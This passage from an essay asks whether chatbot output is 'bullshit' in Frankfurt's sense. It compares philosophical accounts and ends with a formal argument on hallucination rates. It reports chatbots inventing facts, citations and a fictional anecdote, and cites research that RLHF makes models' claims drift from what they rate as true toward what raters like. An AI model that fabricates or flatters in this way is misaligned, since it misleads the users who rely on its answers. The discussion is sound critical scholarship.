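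The claim that bullshitters are indifferent to what their audience believes is also doubtful. In *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, Stokke and Fallis (2025) discuss Louise, who wants to sell Tom an umbrella before his trip to Chicago. She tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, though she believes the opposite. Louise needs Tom to believe her, or he won't buy the umbrella. If she is bullshitting, bullshitters can care a great deal about what their audience believes. Not everybody will agree that she is, and Stokke and Fallis themselves used to classify such cases as plain lying. They now explore an argument for calling them both lying and bullshitting.

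Carson also denies that bullshitters must intend to deceive. A student may fill an exam page hoping to get a mark for writing something, though she knows the examiner will see through it. Some philosophers speak of "bald-faced" bullshitting, and regard Donald Trump and Boris Johnson as specialists in it. Frankfurt might class such talk with the "bull session", in which friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex and all understand that nobody has to stand by them. He distinguishes this from bullshit because nobody is pretending. But the student submits her page as an answer, and a politician at a press conference isn't chatting among friends. Pascal is also hard to square with the requirement of an intent to deceive, because she seems to have hidden nothing about what she was doing, unless colourful speech counts as a disguise. Some philosophers who apply the word to chatbots drop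 the requirement and call the result "soft" bullshit.

The supposed incompatibility between bullshitting and lying has held up least well. In Stokke and Fallis's example, the Fourth of July orator also tells a story about George Washington chopping down a cherry tree, which she has researched and firmly believes to be false. She tells it to look patriotic. She is lying because she asserts what she believes to be false, and bullshitting because she would have told the story whatever she believed. Frankfurt accepted the general point that someone can do both at once in a later reply to the philosopher G. A. Cohen. He wrote that advertisers usually decide what to say without caring what the truth is, and that some of them also know that what they say is false.

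That admission does little harm to the rest of his view, since people can know a fact and not care about it. But it means that proving a speaker knew the truth doesn't clear her of bullshitting.

### Faults in the text

In *Deeper into Bullshit*, the best-known reply to Frankfurt, Cohen notes that the Oxford English Dictionary has two entries for the noun, one for "nonsense, rubbish" and one for "trivial or insincere talk or writing". Frankfurt describes the insincere kind, which depends on the speaker's state of mind. Nonsense is a feature of what someone has said or written, so a sincere person can produce it. Cohen found a good deal of it in academic philosophy. He quotes a sentence by the French Marxist Étienne Balibar as a wonderful specimen of bullshit, and adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker.

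The fault that most interests Cohen is "unclarifiable unclarity". A text has it if nobody can restate it clearly in a form still recognisable as what the text said. He borrows a test from a colleague, Arthur Brown, which is to add or remove a "not" and see whether the statement sounds any less plausible. A reader who finds both versions equally plausible hasn't grasped a claim. Failing the test is enough to show that a statement is unclear, but some unclear statements pass it. Cohen exempts poetry and other obscure writing that stimulates thought. He also accepts that texts can be bullshit for other reasons, such as terrible arguments or uncheckable speculation, like the remark that people spend much more time thinking about sex than they did a hundred years ago.

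The librarian's chatbot answer does well on Brown's test, because "Tool loss is not an important consideration for any lending programme" is clearly less plausible than the original. She can understand every sentence of the answer but learns almost nothing from it. Unclarifiable unclarity therefore describes bad theory much better than it describes the usual chatbot padding.

Frankfurt replied, according to Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), that Cohen had refused to define his key term. Cohen's account leaves open what counts as clear, how much of a text has to be unclear, and how anyone can tell that it will stay that way. A difficult book may look absurd until scholars work out what is original in it. The objection is fair, and Cohen himself says that the way to clear Hegel of the charge is to show that his writing makes sense. But the objection shows only that Cohen's kind of bullshit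 is hard to identify, not that it doesn't exist. Frankfurt didn't doubt Cohen's claim that there were many other kinds besides his own, and according to Reitsma he accepted that bullshit can be a product as well as an activity.

Cohen also had a practical reason for judging the text. Readers can see the text but not the process behind it, and it is unfair to accuse honest people of not caring about truth. This is sound advice for a book reviewer but less useful for explaining why the fault occurs, because identical texts can have different causes, as in the example of the consultant's five per cent.

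### Inquiry and evidence

Other philosophers also place the fault in the speaker but differ from Frankfurt on what the speaker neglects. In 2017 Stokke and Fallis proposed that a bullshitter is indifferent to inquiry, the shared project of finding things out by talking. They treat a conversation as a series of questions under discussion, such as when the bus leaves. Cova quotes their definition, on which a person bullshits about a question if she offers an answer and is concerned neither that it be one her evidence suggests is true nor that it be one her evidence suggests is false. This covers Carson's politician, who is careful to say only true things but has no interest in settling the question about the judges. It also separates bullshitters from most liars, who want the question settled with a false answer.

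But the definition seems too broad. Cova imagines Bob, whose illness gives him very good days and very bad ones. Everybody keeps asking how he is, and he has got into the habit of saying "fine" without thinking. Under the definition, Bob is bullshitting, and so is nearly everyone else who answers that question.

The more recent argument from Stokke and Fallis looks at the speaker's reasons. A speaker S who says p is not guided by the truth if both of these hold:

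- if S believed that p is true, S would say p for reasons R;
- if S believed that p is false, S would say p for the same reasons R.

To sell the umbrella, Louise would say that it always rains in Chicago, whether or not she believed it, so she is bullshitting as well as lying. Jerry, who would rather watch television than go to Ben's for dinner, claims to be eating with his mother that night. If he really had been, he would have said so because it was true, so he is only lying. Stokke and Fallis concede that this depends on details the story leaves out, since a Jerry determined to avoid Ben's dinner by any means would be a bullshitter too. Their test is still more definite than a general charge of not caring, because it depends on what would change if the speaker's belief changed. An experimenter could in principle find that out, given some way to measure or alter the belief.

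Briciu (2021) instead treats bullshit as carelessness about the evidence for what one says, and as a way of misleading people rather than deceiving them. In Victor Moberger's version, which Cova discusses, the fault is a lack of conscientiousness. A believer in astrology may sincerely want to say true things but never do what is needed to find out whether astrology works. It is hard to count this person as a bullshitter on Frankfurt's account, because they aren't indifferent to truth.

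Cova answers with the example of John, who trusts television documentaries and repeats what he hears in them. He hears in one that homeopathy can cure cancer, and in another that it doesn't work. John is equally careless each time, but it would be odd to say that he is talking bullshit when he repeats the second claim. Most people know most things in roughly the way John does. If repeating what they know in this way is bullshit, nearly all conversation is bullshit and the word is useless.

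### Sentences that only sound deep

In 2015 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues ran an experiment on bullshit, which they defined as something that "implies but does not contain adequate meaning or truth". They wanted statements that nobody had meant, so, as Cova explains, they took them from computer programs that assemble sentences at random, such as "The New Age Bullshit Generator" and "Wisdom of Chopra". Participants then rated how profound the statements were.

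Some people found them profound. Later studies that Cova cites found that people who rated the statements as more profound also reported being more moved by them, and that cheerful statements tended to get higher ratings than gloomy ones. Another group of psychologists built a scientific version of the test, which mixes real statements about thermodynamics with sentences that only use its vocabulary. Cova couldn't tell which was which when given one of each.

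These results show that a sentence can seem deep even when no one meant anything by it. This is a problem for any definition that depends on a speaker's attitude, because a random generator has no attitude. Craig Dalton objected that the sentences weren't bullshit, since a reader might still get some insight from them. Cohen's exemption for suggestive writing would partly support him. But the insight would come mostly from the reader, as it would if they found it in tea leaves.

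Cova's own definition also concerns the product. He begins with a joke about a restaurant whose "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree" is fish and potatoes. The name is accurate, and its writer cared about accuracy, since nobody would use it for venison. It is bullshit because it makes the dish sound like more than it is. For Cova, a claim is bullshit if it looks like an interesting contribution to some inquiry, or somebody presents it as one, but a minimally competent inquirer would find on closer inspection that it contributes much less. This inquirer needs only to know the basics of the subject and be willing to ask what the claim means and check what is easy to look up. The claim may turn out to be meaningless, false, trivial, irrelevant or impossible to support.

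This lets Cova explain the harm without appealing to the speaker's habits. Bullshit is enjoyable until someone inspects it, so people who enjoy it have a reason not to inspect it and to resent anyone who does. The weak point is the word "interesting", which he admits using intuitively and which depends on the audience. The definition is also broad. Cova accepts that it covers telling a badly injured stranger "Help is on its way" with no idea whether it is.

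### A student, an advertiser and a believer

Three cases show the differences. A student who hasn't revised has to explain why the Roman Republic fell, and writes a confident page about political, economic and social factors. An advertiser knows that a trial of a diet pill found no benefit, and writes that scientists tested the pill for twelve weeks. She is paltering, which means using a true statement to lead people to the wrong conclusion. An admirer of an obscure philosopher repeats one of his meaningless sentences, sincerely believing it is profound.

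| What makes something bullshit | Student | Advertiser | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference to truth | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Indifference to inquiry (the 2017 definition) | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Carelessness about evidence | Yes | No | Usually |
| Unclarifiable text | Only if nobody can make the page clear | No | Yes |
| Impressive until someone inspects it | Yes, unless the guesses are good | Yes | Yes |

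The student comes closest to a case everyone agrees on, though she isn't indifferent to the truth in quite the way the orator is. She wants to be right, because right answers get marks, but she writes just as confidently when she has no idea. Frankfurt expected bullshit wherever people have to speak about more than they know, and an exam is a good example. Cova separates the act of bullshitting from the bullshit produced, so if her guesses happen to be informative, he could still say that she was bullshitting, although what she wrote wasn't bullshit. He says the same of pseudo-experts who impress a lay audience with a few memorised facts.

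The accounts disagree most about the advertiser. She knows the evidence, checks her wording and wants customers to reach a particular false conclusion, which makes her more like a liar than like the orator. Reitsma describes an agency making a similar commercial. One colleague, Winnie, knows that it is dishonest, while another, Edwina, has never wondered whether the pill works. Edwina has worked tirelessly to get every word and image right, but only to increase sales. She is a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, and her effort shows that someone can be indifferent to truth and still work carefully. Customers would see the same commercial whichever woman had written it, and Reitsma counts both as bullshitters because it insinuates something false.

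Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In* helps explain the believer's case by distinguishing speaking bullshit from bullshitting. If a reputable newspaper falls for a fake story, readers who trust the paper and pass the story on are speaking bullshit, but they aren't bullshitting, because somebody else produced it. They haven't been negligent either. The philosopher's admirer is just as sincere, but is perhaps more to blame for not asking what the sentence meant.

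### Slop without bullshit, and bullshit without slop

Slop and Frankfurt's bullshit can occur together or separately. The four invented examples below all come from people writing for the librarian.

| | The writer cared whether it was true | The writer didn't care |
|---|---|---|
| **Most readers would call it slop** | "Members raised a number of important points about tools and discussed possible next steps", in a summary checked against the minutes | "Studies consistently show that clear policies reduce losses", from someone who never looked for a study |
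| **Few readers would** | "The library lost 14 of its 220 tools last year", from the loan records | "A 2019 survey in the *Journal of Tool Lending* put losses at 6.3 per cent", when neither the survey nor the journal exists |

The summary of the meeting is empty, but it is accurate and its writer was conscientious, so on Frankfurt's account it isn't bullshit. The invented survey is bullshit, though it is brief, specific and exactly what the librarian asked for. Those qualities make it more dangerous than the padding, because she has no reason to be suspicious until she looks for the journal. If the writer knew there was no such survey, the sentence is also a lie, as Frankfurt's later concession allows. When a chatbot produces a sentence like this, people usually call it a "hallucination", which leaves open what attitude, if any, the chatbot had to the claim.

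Frankfurt ultimately treats the attitude behind bull as essential, and he denies that bull has to be trivial or short of meaning. He still connects it with emptiness, and likes the dictionary's comparison of bull to "hot air", speech that tells the listener no more than if the speaker had breathed out.

Cova's account therefore fits "confident, empty prose" best. The confidence makes the librarian's answer look like a contribution, but a moment's inspection shows that it contains no number and no identifiable study. The fit isn't perfect, because some slop is too dull to look interesting even at first. A greater drawback for anyone studying causes is that the definition groups padding with fabrication, since the invented survey also fails inspection. Frankfurt's definition separates the two, but applying it to a chatbot requires some sense in which a chatbot could care, or fail to care, whether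 a sentence is true.

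## Whether a chatbot can be indifferent to truth

People were calling ChatGPT a bullshitter within weeks of its release in November 2022. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) quotes an early article by Ethan Mollick, who warned that ChatGPT would invent evidence for a dinosaur civilisation if asked. The fullest defence of the charge came in June 2024, when the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater published *ChatGPT is bullshit*. According to Times Higher Education, people have read the paper more than 400,000 times. Much of the later debate consists of replies to it.

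### The argument

The main argument has five steps:

1. Developers build ChatGPT to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it.
2. Nothing in that aim concerns whether the text is true.
3. ChatGPT therefore has no concern for the truth of what it writes.
4. Speech without concern for its truth is bullshit. It is "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and "soft" otherwise.
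5. Everything ChatGPT writes is therefore bullshit, at least of the soft kind, including the true statements.

Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is unconcerned with truth whether or not it has a mind. Without intentions, they reason, it can't intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have come from developers who designed it to sound convincing. Such a program will still be right more often than chance, because people mostly write true sentences and this makes it more likely to produce them. But human bullshitters also mix in a good deal of truth, since it makes the rest more convincing.

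Frankfurt called the intent to deceive necessary for bullshit, in a passage quoted in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a Language Log blog post about the paper. Soft bullshit lacks that intent, but Hicks and colleagues answer that some of Frankfurt's own examples lack it too, including Fania Pascal's remark about the run-over dog. They also think that careless talk does the same harm with or without that intent, because it weakens respect for the difference between true and false.

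Hicks and colleagues consider the objection that a rock also has no concern for truth, yet nobody calls it a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like statements of fact, and that its design makes them convincing. The person using it may be a bullshitter too, such as a student who hands in its essay without caring whether the essay is right. Students can also bullshit with a thesaurus, but ChatGPT writes the essay itself. Hicks and colleagues therefore call it a "bullshit machine", something between a tool and a human bullshitter.

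Hicks and colleagues are more tentative in arguing that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, because this would require it to have something like an intention. They suggest two ways it might. First, training resembles selective breeding, and some philosophers think selection can direct a thing towards a goal much as an intention does. ChatGPT's goal would be to pass for an ordinary conversational partner. Second, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended treating a system as if it had beliefs and wants when this helps to predict what it will do. Hicks and colleagues think that assuming ChatGPT wants to tell the truth leads to bad predictions, and that assuming it wants to seem like a person leads to better ones.

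A wish to seem like a person doesn't always explain what a chatbot says. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) prints a transcript in which a user asks a chatbot for the time in Tokyo and it answers 3:47 in the afternoon. When the user points out that it has no live data, the chatbot agrees and apologises. A wish to seem like a person might explain the invented time, but it hardly explains the admission, which reminds the user that the chatbot is a machine.

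Hicks and colleagues also object to the word "hallucination". In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a short version of the paper for general readers, they contrast ChatGPT with Macbeth, whose eyes usually show him what is there but fail when he sees a dagger floating in front of him. They argue that ChatGPT predicts the next token whether it is right or wrong, so a false sentence isn't a failed attempt to represent the world. They reject "confabulation" for a similar reason, because it suggests that the program fills gaps in an otherwise real memory.

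They also worry that the word "hallucination" encourages people to think of the program as a mind and lets them blame it for mistakes that are the fault of its makers or users. The word also suggests that better inputs, such as a database, will cure the problem.

The fact that a chatbot produces true and false statements by the same process is weaker evidence of indifference to truth than it seems. A good doctor reasons in much the same way whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, and nobody concludes that the doctor ignores the patient's illness. Indifference depends on whether the process responds to the facts, and a description of next-token prediction is not enough to settle that.

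### What the training rewards

The claim that developers build a chatbot only to produce human-like text fits a base model reasonably well, but it leaves out much of the later training. In RLHF, a rater who notices a mistake can prefer the other answer, and training on problems with checkable answers rewards only correct answers. These problems cover a narrow range of questions, but training on them is enough to make it false to say of chatbots in general that nothing in the aim concerns truth.

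DeVilling's version of the charge does not depend on what a chatbot cares about. He places the indifference in RLHF, which he thinks rewards fluency, helpfulness and a pleasant tone but not accuracy, and calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". His first example is a chatbot that tells a customer a package should arrive in three to five business days, though it has no access to the shipping records. A rater without the records might well prefer this answer to "I don't know".

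This is a plausible account of the package, but DeVilling goes too far when he writes that truth has no influence on the reward. He mentions himself that Anthropic includes truthfulness among its training principles. A safer claim is that raters reward accuracy as far as they are able and willing to check it. If so, the indifference would be worst where checking is hardest, which researchers can test.

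Even if a training objective ignored truth, the trained system might still track it. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, compares a chatbot to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. He thinks it is misleading to call a system indifferent to truth when it tracks truth indirectly, though how well it does so depends on the training data and later tuning.

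A reader commenting under the article objects that the magnetic pole and the geographic pole are different places, and that a compass becomes erratic near them. Routledge's comparison still holds, and the objection arguably makes it more useful. A text predictor is a good guide wherever the likely sentence is also the true one, as it is for Shakespeare's plays, just as a compass is a good guide wherever the two poles lie in roughly the same direction. The likely sentence may be false when a misconception is popular, or when hardly anybody has written about the question, such as how many drills a particular library loses.

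Hicks and colleagues already accept that ChatGPT is right more often than chance, but they think this accuracy is a by-product and shows no concern for truth. Both sides can be right, since Hicks and colleagues are describing what the system aims at and the other side is describing how its output varies with the facts.

How a listener should treat a false claim depends on whether the speaker was keeping track of the truth. In *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, Landes (2025) imagines a friend who likes people to think he is an insomniac and says he slept three hours. If he always understates how long he slept, a listener who knows this can conclude that he slept longer. If he picked three only because it sounded low, the listener learns nothing about his night. Landes thinks chatbots are like the friend in the second case, because nothing in them could care about the right answer.

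Yet a chatbot's answer often does carry information. Someone who knows that it is usually right about capital cities has good reason to believe it when it names Ottawa as Canada's. On the librarian's question about missing tools, the chatbot may be no better than the friend. Landes advises using chatbots for things you can check yourself, such as a piece of code or a moral argument, and this advice works in both cases. He imagines a bored gallery visitor who says, only to sound clever, that the village behind Monet's haystacks shows both stasis and change. A companion looks at the painting, sees that it does, and so learns this from the painting rather than from the visitor.

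A chatbot's aim is open to dispute because philosophers disagree about how a thing gets its function. *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) separates several accounts, including one by the philosopher Larry Wright, for whom a thing's function is roughly whatever it does that explains why it is there. On this account, giving correct answers would probably be part of a chatbot's function, since people would stop using one that was nearly always wrong. If its function is only what one stage of training rewarded, Hicks and colleagues have a better case.

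### Not caring and being unable to care

The Fourth of July orator doesn't care whether his history is accurate but could have cared, which isn't true of a chatbot if it has no attitudes. Fisher points out that Hicks and colleagues treat the absence of an attitude as a kind of indifference, and that a critic could insist that indifference requires a positive state of not caring. Ordinary usage gives the critic some support, because saying that somebody is indifferent to opera usually implies that they could have liked it, and few people would say it of an object.

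David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan make a related objection in a 2025 reply. They argue that human bullshitters can at least care about the truth, whereas it is very doubtful that language models can, so comparing the two anthropomorphises the models. This is awkward for Hicks and colleagues, who wanted to replace "hallucination" partly because the word made chatbots sound human. Wyatt explains the objection in detail in *Output first*, a set of slides for a talk.

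Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, argues that recent critics have been too quick to call language models bullshitters. In Tigard's view, the output may resemble bullshit, but the models lack the intentions and aims that Frankfurt attributes to a bullshitter. If the models do lack them, the objection is right on Frankfurt's account. It is weaker against the charge of soft bullshit, which Hicks and colleagues defined as not requiring an intention to mislead.

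Routledge thinks that none of Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan fully answers the argument on its own terms. His own reply, summarised in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, is that bullshitters neglect the truth in pursuit of some ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script and someone singing a song are both indifferent to whether the words are true, but neither is bullshitting. He thinks the accusation against chatbots fails because they have no motive that threatens the truth either.

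The actor is a good counterexample to the claim that indifference to truth alone makes speech bullshit, but a definition could exclude fiction and performance. Theatre audiences don't take an actor's lines as information, whereas the librarian took the chatbot's answer as information. Requiring an ulterior motive also excludes too much, because Pascal's remark is one of Frankfurt's main examples and she had no obvious motive beyond complaining about her throat.

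If someone with motives must be involved, the company is an obvious candidate. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, in a 2023 article, defined the bullshit of language models by what their designers intend and denied that AI has beliefs in any meaningful sense. This view puts the responsibility on people who can bear it, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose two companies release chatbots that give identical answers, but one company tried hard to make its chatbot accurate and the other only wanted to keep customers talking. On a strict version of this view, only the second chatbot produces bullshit, and a reader couldn't tell from the answers which one that was.

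### Wind, stones and loudspeakers

A harder question is whether a chatbot says anything. Fisher argues that making the right sound or shape isn't enough, since wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi". On the standard view in philosophy of language, speakers say something only if they have the right kind of intention. If chatbots have no intentions, they don't say anything. They then can't be indifferent to the truth of what they say, so the fault wouldn't even be soft bullshit.

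Fisher doesn't think this settles the matter, because a chatbot differs from the wind in two ways. First, its sentences play the part a person's would in a conversation. When somebody asks for the capital of France and "The capital of France is Paris" appears on the screen, the sentence conveys that information whether or not anything intended it. Second, developers designed the system to respond to questions and trained it on sentences that already had meanings.

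*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, a 2025 paper on whether chatbots make assertions, discusses an airport employee who announces a gate change over a loudspeaker. On another day, a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker. Passengers learn the new gate in both cases, but if assertion requires an intention, only the employee has asserted anything. The paper suggests calling the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion".

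However, the airline stands behind its computer's announcement, because someone there decided on the change and set up the system to pass it on. No one at OpenAI decided what ChatGPT would tell the librarian about missing tools, so whether ChatGPT asserts or quasi-asserts, she has no one to ask how they know.

### Fisher's missing check

Fisher avoids these questions with a definition that mentions neither attitudes nor speakers. A system engages in what she calls mindless bullshitting if it answers a fact-seeking prompt with something that can be true or false, but has not first "assessed that content for truth or falsity". The restriction to fact-seeking prompts excludes poems and stories, and would also exclude Routledge's actor. A sentence counts as assessed if some procedure lets information that supports or refutes it affect whether the user sees it.

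Her example is a question about John Major, the British prime minister from 1990 to 1997. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when he fell in a pond, though she knew of no such event. ChatGPT replied that it happened at a garden party or local event in the summer of 1992. It said that Major stepped too close to the edge, fell in, and came out soaked but smiling, and that the public found him more likeable for it. In November she entered the same prompt, and ChatGPT replied that there was no documented incident of this kind and that she might be misremembering.

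ChatGPT seemed to Fisher to have started checking its answers, but she adds in a footnote that it probably hadn't, because other users were still getting false stories from the same or similar prompts. The second answer alone can't show that ChatGPT checked anything. OpenAI might have trained the model on examples that deny knowledge of unlikely events, which would make "there is no historical record" the most likely continuation. By Fisher's definition, the denial would then be mindless bullshitting just as the garden party was, even though it was probably true.

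A program might check an answer before showing it, by comparing it with existing text online and deleting or flagging anything doubtful. Or it might recognise a factual question at the start and pass it to a search engine. Fisher thinks that ChatGPT isn't bullshitting when it uses Wolfram Alpha, a tool that can work out the distance between two cities from their coordinates. Hicks and colleagues object that ChatGPT writes its requests to Wolfram Alpha by predicting text, as it writes everything else, and that it sometimes sends the wrong query or misreads the reply. Fisher acknowledges such failures too, so the two papers largely agree on how the system behaves but disagree on whether to call it bullshitting.

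Her standard is deliberately low, requiring neither a true answer nor a good source. A chatbot that finds a figure for missing tools on an unreliable website and repeats it isn't bullshitting, just as a person who trusted that website wouldn't be. She also considers a system that checks everything and releases only the falsehoods, which would be more like lying than bullshitting.

This definition is practical because an engineer can find out whether a chatbot consulted a source before answering. It is harder to apply when the chatbot answers without one. Fisher holds that, "as far as we know", ordinary text generation involves no assessment of truth. But if a network computes something like the truth of a sentence before writing it, and the result affects its choice of words, it may have assessed the truth without a separate checking step.

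### Judging the answers

Hicks and colleagues accept that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right. Gunkel and Coghlan find this unhelpful, and Wyatt illustrates why with two cases. In one, ChatGPT gives him five recent articles on a philosophical theory of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude acts as a hard-headed referee for his draft and finds real flaws in the argument, which he then fixes. Most people would call the list bullshit but not the referee report, whereas the Hicks account counts both as bullshit.

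Gunkel and Coghlan would therefore judge the output. They agree that chatbots sometimes produce bullshit, and recognise it by flaws such as falsehood, exaggeration, bad logic, shallowness and sentences that only sound profound. They also argue that models tuned for correctness do seem to track the truth, so total indifference to truth can't easily explain why some of these models' answers are still bullshit, but flaws in the answers can.

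Hicks and colleagues could reply that a word for how something was produced can be useful even when it applies to good results. A teacher who discovers that a pupil guessed every answer in a test learns something important about the right answers too. This is a reasonable defence of "bullshit" as a general warning. But the label doesn't help the librarian decide which of several chatbot answers to keep, because it applies to all of them.

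Wyatt adds the definition he finds missing in Gunkel and Coghlan by simplifying Cova's account, on which bullshit seems more interesting than it is. For Wyatt, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. An answer is more likely to fail in this way if it is false, vague, trivial, irrelevant or invented. Wyatt's definition fits the complaint about slop better than the others do, because it covers the padded paragraph about clear policies and engaged communities without any claim about how the paragraph was produced.

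The definition also covers honest mistakes. The consultant who misread the loan records gave the librarian a wrong figure that didn't help her. That counts as bullshit, even though he had looked at the evidence and reported what he thought it showed. Many people would want a separate word for error.

Wyatt defines the activity of bullshitting as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. Whether a chatbot is doing this can depend on the question. He imagines a model that was trained only on medical articles from this century and always attempts an answer. If someone asks when Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born, the model is likely to produce bullshit because medical journals seldom mention her. A model trained on a great deal of early American history is not. The threshold is lenient, since a process that invents two references in every five would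 not count as bullshitting. But researchers could measure whether a model meets it without deciding whether the model has a mind.

Wyatt admits that Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons aren't decisive, because a more sophisticated account of the process might also separate good answers from bad. Fisher's account comes close, since it distinguishes answers that have some check behind them, though it doesn't sort answers by quality.

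### Working aims and working beliefs

Liang and colleagues treat AI systems as agents that can bullshit "in Frankfurt's full sense". They define a system's effective intent as the outcomes it prioritises and its effective belief as the way it represents reality internally, neither of which requires consciousness or a human kind of mind.

As a stand-in for belief, Liang and colleagues use the probability a model gives to a statement being true when asked about it in a multiple-choice question. They compare this with what the model tells a user. If its claims follow the probabilities, the model isn't indifferent to truth, even when it is mistaken. If it regularly claims the opposite of what it rates as probable, they regard that as lying. They use "bullshit" only for claims that have little to do with the probabilities.

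This is close to Stokke and Fallis's test, which asks whether speakers would have said the same thing for the same reasons if their beliefs had been different. It also makes indifference a matter of degree. For Hicks and colleagues, a chatbot is indifferent because of the kind of thing it is, so none of its answers can be more indifferent than another.

But "effective" weakens the words it modifies. Imagine a satnav that represents every road correctly but announces "fastest route" while sending drivers past the petrol stations of a company that paid for the traffic. It has an effective aim and an effective belief, and its announcements don't match its map. Most drivers would still say that the manufacturer had deceived them. An effective intent may be all a researcher needs to predict a system's behaviour, but it doesn't establish whom to blame, which the drivers also want to know.

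The measure of belief is also open to doubt. A multiple-choice answer is also model output, so a mismatch might show only that the model responds differently to different formats. Bergstrom and Ogbunu would deny that either response expresses a belief.

### Disputes about words and disputes about models

More evidence wouldn't settle whether the apology in the Tokyo transcript is bullshit. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that Frankfurt's charge doesn't apply to apologies, because nobody expects them to track the truth as assertions do. Someone could widen the word to cover apologies made with indifference to whether they succeed as apologies. The paper concedes that the answer depends on what people decide to mean by "bullshit".

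The same is true of much of the wider argument. The table covers whether each of three chatbot answers to the librarian counts as bullshit or bullshitting, assuming everybody knows exactly how the chatbot produced it.

| Answer | Hicks and colleagues | Fisher | Wyatt | Routledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About five per cent", which is correct, with no check | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "About five per cent", which is wrong, from a poor website the chatbot looked up | Yes | No | Yes | No |
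| A survey that doesn't exist, with no check | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Fisher and Wyatt give opposite verdicts on both of the first two answers, though they don't disagree about the facts, because she considers how an answer was produced and he considers whether it helped. Routledge would not call any of the answers bullshit, but he suggests words for particular faults, including "botsplaining" for confident explanations with no basis, which would suit the invented survey, and "botlicking" for flattery.

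The choice of word may still have consequences. Hicks and colleagues prefer the word "bullshit" because they think it will make people more careful and keep the blame on the right people. Routledge argues that it does more harm than good in universities, because it encourages bans and makes it harder to teach students to question what a chatbot tells them. Who is right depends on how students and teachers react. A survey that Routledge cites found that 88 per cent of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment in 2025, up from 53 per cent in 2024. The word evidently hasn't deterred many of them, though the figures don't show what they would have done without it.

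Other disagreements are about the models, and researchers can test them. They can find out whether a chatbot is less accurate where raters can't check it, as DeVilling's account suggests, and whether a network's internal activity carries information about truth that affects what it writes. Liang and colleagues report that two models' claims followed the facts the models had been given fairly closely before RLHF, and much less closely afterwards. If that is right, next-token prediction alone can't explain the change, because the models predicted tokens both before and after RLHF.

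## Text prediction as an explanation

A common explanation of both complaints is that a chatbot only predicts text. On this account, it states falsehoods confidently because a false sentence can be as plausible as a true one, and it writes generic prose because the likeliest sentence is often one that would fit almost anywhere. Part of the first claim has been proved mathematically. Whether the second holds depends heavily on how the program picks its words.

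### Guessing birthdays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although he was born in the autumn.

Errors in the training text may explain some answers like these. But Kalai and colleagues prove that even a model trained on error-free text can be bound to make false statements. Their proof compares writing a true statement with recognising one, which is in some sense easier.

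Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A tester draws a statement from the training distribution half the time and a random error the other half, and a classifier has to say whether each is valid. Any language model can do this job if the tester counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is then:

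err ≥ 2 · err_v − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_v is the share of the tester's statements that the model misclassifies. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's statements that clear the threshold and the share of real statements that do.

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The best prediction gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. No date clears the threshold, so δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364 in 365.

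A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid all this, but it would be bad at predicting documents in which people state birthdays, and its δ would be large. Training on the prediction loss tends to make δ small, because when δ is large, simply rescaling some of the probabilities would lower the loss.

This also helps to explain why the answers sound confident. The model's uncertainty about the birthday is in how its probabilities are spread over 365 dates, which a single answer doesn't show. Documents usually state a birthday without hedging, so a program that imitates them will too. A user who asked DeepSeek-V3 only once would have had no hint that the next answer would be different.

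The proof applies to any system that fits the distribution of a body of text, whether or not it works word by word, so the popular version of the explanation is wrong on this detail. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem matters most for arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern would let anyone work out. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year in which *The Shining* was published. The number of tools that a particular library loses is another. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors that depends on the singleton rate s, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once:

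err ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and the limit holds with at least 99 per cent probability. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once among a billion examples, the middle terms subtract about one percentage point, so a model with δ near zero should get at least 19 per cent of birthdays wrong.

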